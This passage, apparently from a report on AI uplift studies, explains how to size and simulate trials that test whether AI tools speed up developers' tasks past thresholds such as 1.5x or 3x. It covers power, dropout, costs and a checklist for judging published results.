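| Tasks in total | 168 | 312 |
| Standard error | 0.132 | 0.137 |
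| Power | 81% | 81% |
| Estimate needed to reject the null hypothesis | 1.33x | 2.65x |

The first plan could also keep its 12 people and give them 16 tasks each, but that makes 192 tasks instead of 168.

Even when the second trial succeeds, it confirms only that the speedup is above 2x. An estimate of exactly 3x would have a 95% interval from about 2.3x to 4.0x.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends an α of 0.005, which would raise the number of people to 24 in the first plan and 44 in the second, with 12 tasks each.

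### How the plans fail

In the next table, one assumption changes at a time, while the numbers of people and tasks stay the same. The power figures come from the formula with the t-test's cutoff.

| Change | Power, 1.5x against 1x | Power, 3x against 2x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 81% |
| σ is 0.8 instead of 0.62 | 68% | 75% |
| Person-level spread is 0.2 higher | 60% | 65% |
| True speedup is a tenth lower (1.35x and 2.7x) | 56% | 56% |

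The trial loses the most power if the true speedup is slightly smaller than assumed, and planners can't measure the speedup before the trial. They can measure σ in a pilot, but the person-level spread is harder to measure, so it is sensible to recruit a few more people than the plan requires.

These calculations still assume that participants finish all their tasks, because the formula has no term for unfinished ones. If participants abandon the slowest tenth of their AI-forbidden tasks, the bias cuts the power of either plan to a little over 50%. A small trial's result can be sensitive to who finishes. In METR's early-2025 trial, the slowdown rose from 19% to 42% when Becker and colleagues analysed only the developers who had completed all their AI-forbidden tasks. This excluded three developers, so chance could explain some of the change.

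### Replacing the formula with a simulation

When several assumptions are doubtful, planners can simulate many trials, analyse each one as they would the real trial, and count how often they reach the right answer. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) explains how to do this for mixed models, which treat both people and tasks as samples from larger populations. It notes that a formula exists for very simple mixed models, but that simulation works for almost any design researchers can program.

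For the first plan, the steps are:

1. **Draw the people.** Give each of the 14 people a log speedup from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.405 (the logarithm of 1.5) and a standard deviation of 0.3.
2. **Draw the tasks.** Give each person 12 tasks, with forecasts taken at random from a pilot or from past work.
3. **Draw the speedup on each task.** Add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the person's log speedup.
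4. **Withhold some tasks.** For example, remove a tenth of the tasks, mostly those with large speedups. This has to come before the coin flips, as it does in a real trial.
5. **Assign AI and draw the noise.** Allow AI on a random half of each person's remaining tasks. The log time is the log forecast plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.62, minus the log speedup if AI is allowed.
6. **Remove unfinished tasks.** Drop some of the slowest ones, with a higher rate for AI-forbidden tasks.
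7. **Fit the planned model.** Use exactly the analysis and the decision rule that the researchers will use on the real data, and record whether the trial finds a speedup above the threshold, finds one below it, or leaves the question open.
8. **Repeat at least 1,000 times.** The share of trials that reach the right decision is the power.
9. **Repeat with the true speedup at the null hypothesis.** Set the average speedup to 1x, or to 2x for the second plan. The share of trials that find a difference is now the false alarm rate.
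10. **Repeat over a grid of assumptions.** Vary σ, both spreads, the true speedup and the amount of dropout, and choose a design that works across the plausible combinations.

Suppose step 1 gives someone a log speedup of 0.55, or 1.73x, and step 3 subtracts 0.25 for a task that suits AI badly. The speedup on that task is then e^0.30 = 1.35x. If the forecast is 2 hours and the noise is 0.40, the task takes 2 × e^0.40 = 3.0 hours without AI and 3.0 / 1.35 = 2.2 hours with it. The simulated trial records only one of these two times, as a real trial would.

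Kumle and colleagues recommend 1,000 repetitions. If the true power is 80%, the simulated estimate will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of it, which is accurate enough for choosing a sample size. With 100 repetitions, it could easily be off by 8 points.

Step 9 is easy to skip, but it can reveal a faulty analysis. In their examples, Kumle and colleagues count an effect as significant when it is more than 2 standard errors from zero. That works well with dozens of people, but with 14 it produces false alarms in nearly 7% of trials, so the cutoff should be 2.16 standard errors.

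Step 10 protects against choosing convenient values. Kumle and colleagues warn that published effects are often too large, and in one example they reduce theirs by 15% to see how power changes. They also stress that the data behind a simulation must not come from the planned trial. A pilot can supply σ, but its tasks shouldn't then count towards the main result.

#### Examples of simulated power

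*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used this method in an experiment on AI and mental workload, which measured how quickly 20 software engineering students reacted to a signal while working on code with and without AI. Based on 500 simulations, the experiment had 80% power to detect a change of about 5.9% in reaction time. The simulations covered only the main effect of AI because more complex models took too much computing power. The experiment could detect a much smaller effect than either plan here, but reaction time is a different kind of outcome from the time it takes to finish a two-hour task, so the result doesn't mean that 20 people are enough to detect a 1.06x speedup.

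Simulation can also check a sample size formula. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) gives one for studies in which everyone responds to the same items. With 25 items and a planned power of 90%, simulations at four noise levels gave a power between 88% and 90%, so the formula's sample sizes were at worst slightly too small. But the simulated data followed the formula's assumptions, so this is little evidence of how well it would work in trials where people withhold or abandon tasks.

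The same limit applies to any simulation of an uplift trial. It can show how much a given amount of withholding would bias the result, but not how much withholding will happen.

### What the plans cost

The hours below are based on the speedup in total time, which is 1.32x for the first plan and 1.92x for the second. Each participant also needs up to five hours for training, calls and listing tasks, as in METR's early-2025 trial.

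| | 1.5x against 1x | 3x against 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on AI-forbidden tasks | 168 | 312 |
| Hours on AI-allowed tasks | 127 | 162 |
| Hours of training and other overhead | 70 | 130 |
| Total hours | 365 | 604 |
| Hours per person | 26 | 23 |
| Cost at $150 an hour | $55,000 | $91,000 |
| Cost at $50 an hour | $18,000 | $30,000 |

These figures leave out the salaries of the people who run the trial. The rate in the last row would save $37,000 on the first plan, but METR had trouble with withheld tasks at that rate, and the same problem could make the result unusable.

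AI researchers may cost much more than open-source developers. The post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* assumes about $200 an hour for an engineer and suggests that experts in fields such as AI research could cost ten times as much. At $2,000 an hour, the first plan would cost about $730,000 and the second about $1.2 million. A company that uses its own staff doesn't pay these rates directly, but it loses some of their output on the AI-forbidden tasks.

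The cost of a trial rises almost in proportion to the length of its tasks. With eight-hour tasks and the same spreads, the two plans would cost about $190,000 and $300,000 at $150 an hour.

Planners should also recruit more people than they need. For METR's first trial, 51 developers expressed interest, METR narrowed them down to about 20, and 16 finished. If people drop out at the same rate after selection, the first plan should start with about 18 people and the second with about 33. Some tasks will also be left unfinished or dropped. METR's developers completed 246 tasks and didn't complete another 37, so asking for 14 tasks per person is safer than asking for 12.

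Hourly pay gives people no reason to hurry. Becker and colleagues considered a bonus per completed task, but thought it could lead developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Either response would distort the outcome of a trial that measures time, so hourly pay seems the better choice.

### A checklist for judging a finished trial

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends stating a result with the people and tasks studied, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect and its interval, the comparison condition and the study period. It says that a claim that doesn't fit this template usually goes beyond the evidence. The numbers below help readers check whether a claim holds for a speedup threshold.

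Readers can ignore power calculated from the trial's own estimate after the results are in. Kumle and colleagues point out that it adds no information beyond the p-value.

| Number to look for | How to judge it |
|---|---|
| Detectable ratio, set before the trial | It should be no larger than the ratio in question, such as 1.33 for 2x against 1.5x |
| 95% interval for the speedup multiple | It must lie entirely above the threshold to confirm a crossing, or entirely below to rule one out |
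| Number of people | For a ratio of 1.5, about 14 if speedups vary moderately and 26 if they vary a lot |
| σ in each group | 0.62 is typical of two-hour programming tasks with forecasts, and a higher value with AI suggests that speedups vary |
| Person-level spread | If it is missing, the interval may describe only the people who took part |
| Speedup in total time | It can be far below the typical speedup, as with 1.9x and 3x in the second plan |
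| Share of tasks withheld | Above about 12%, even a huge trial may be unable to tell 2x from 1.5x |
| Unfinished tasks in each group | Similar shares are reassuring, while losing the slowest tenth of one group can turn 1.5x into 1.33x |
| Share of AI-forbidden tasks done with AI | At 6% it hardly matters, but at 20% a true 3x looks like 2.4x |
| Length of the longest tasks | The trial provides no direct evidence about longer projects |
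| Model versions and dates of the first and last task | The result describes the AI tools of that period |
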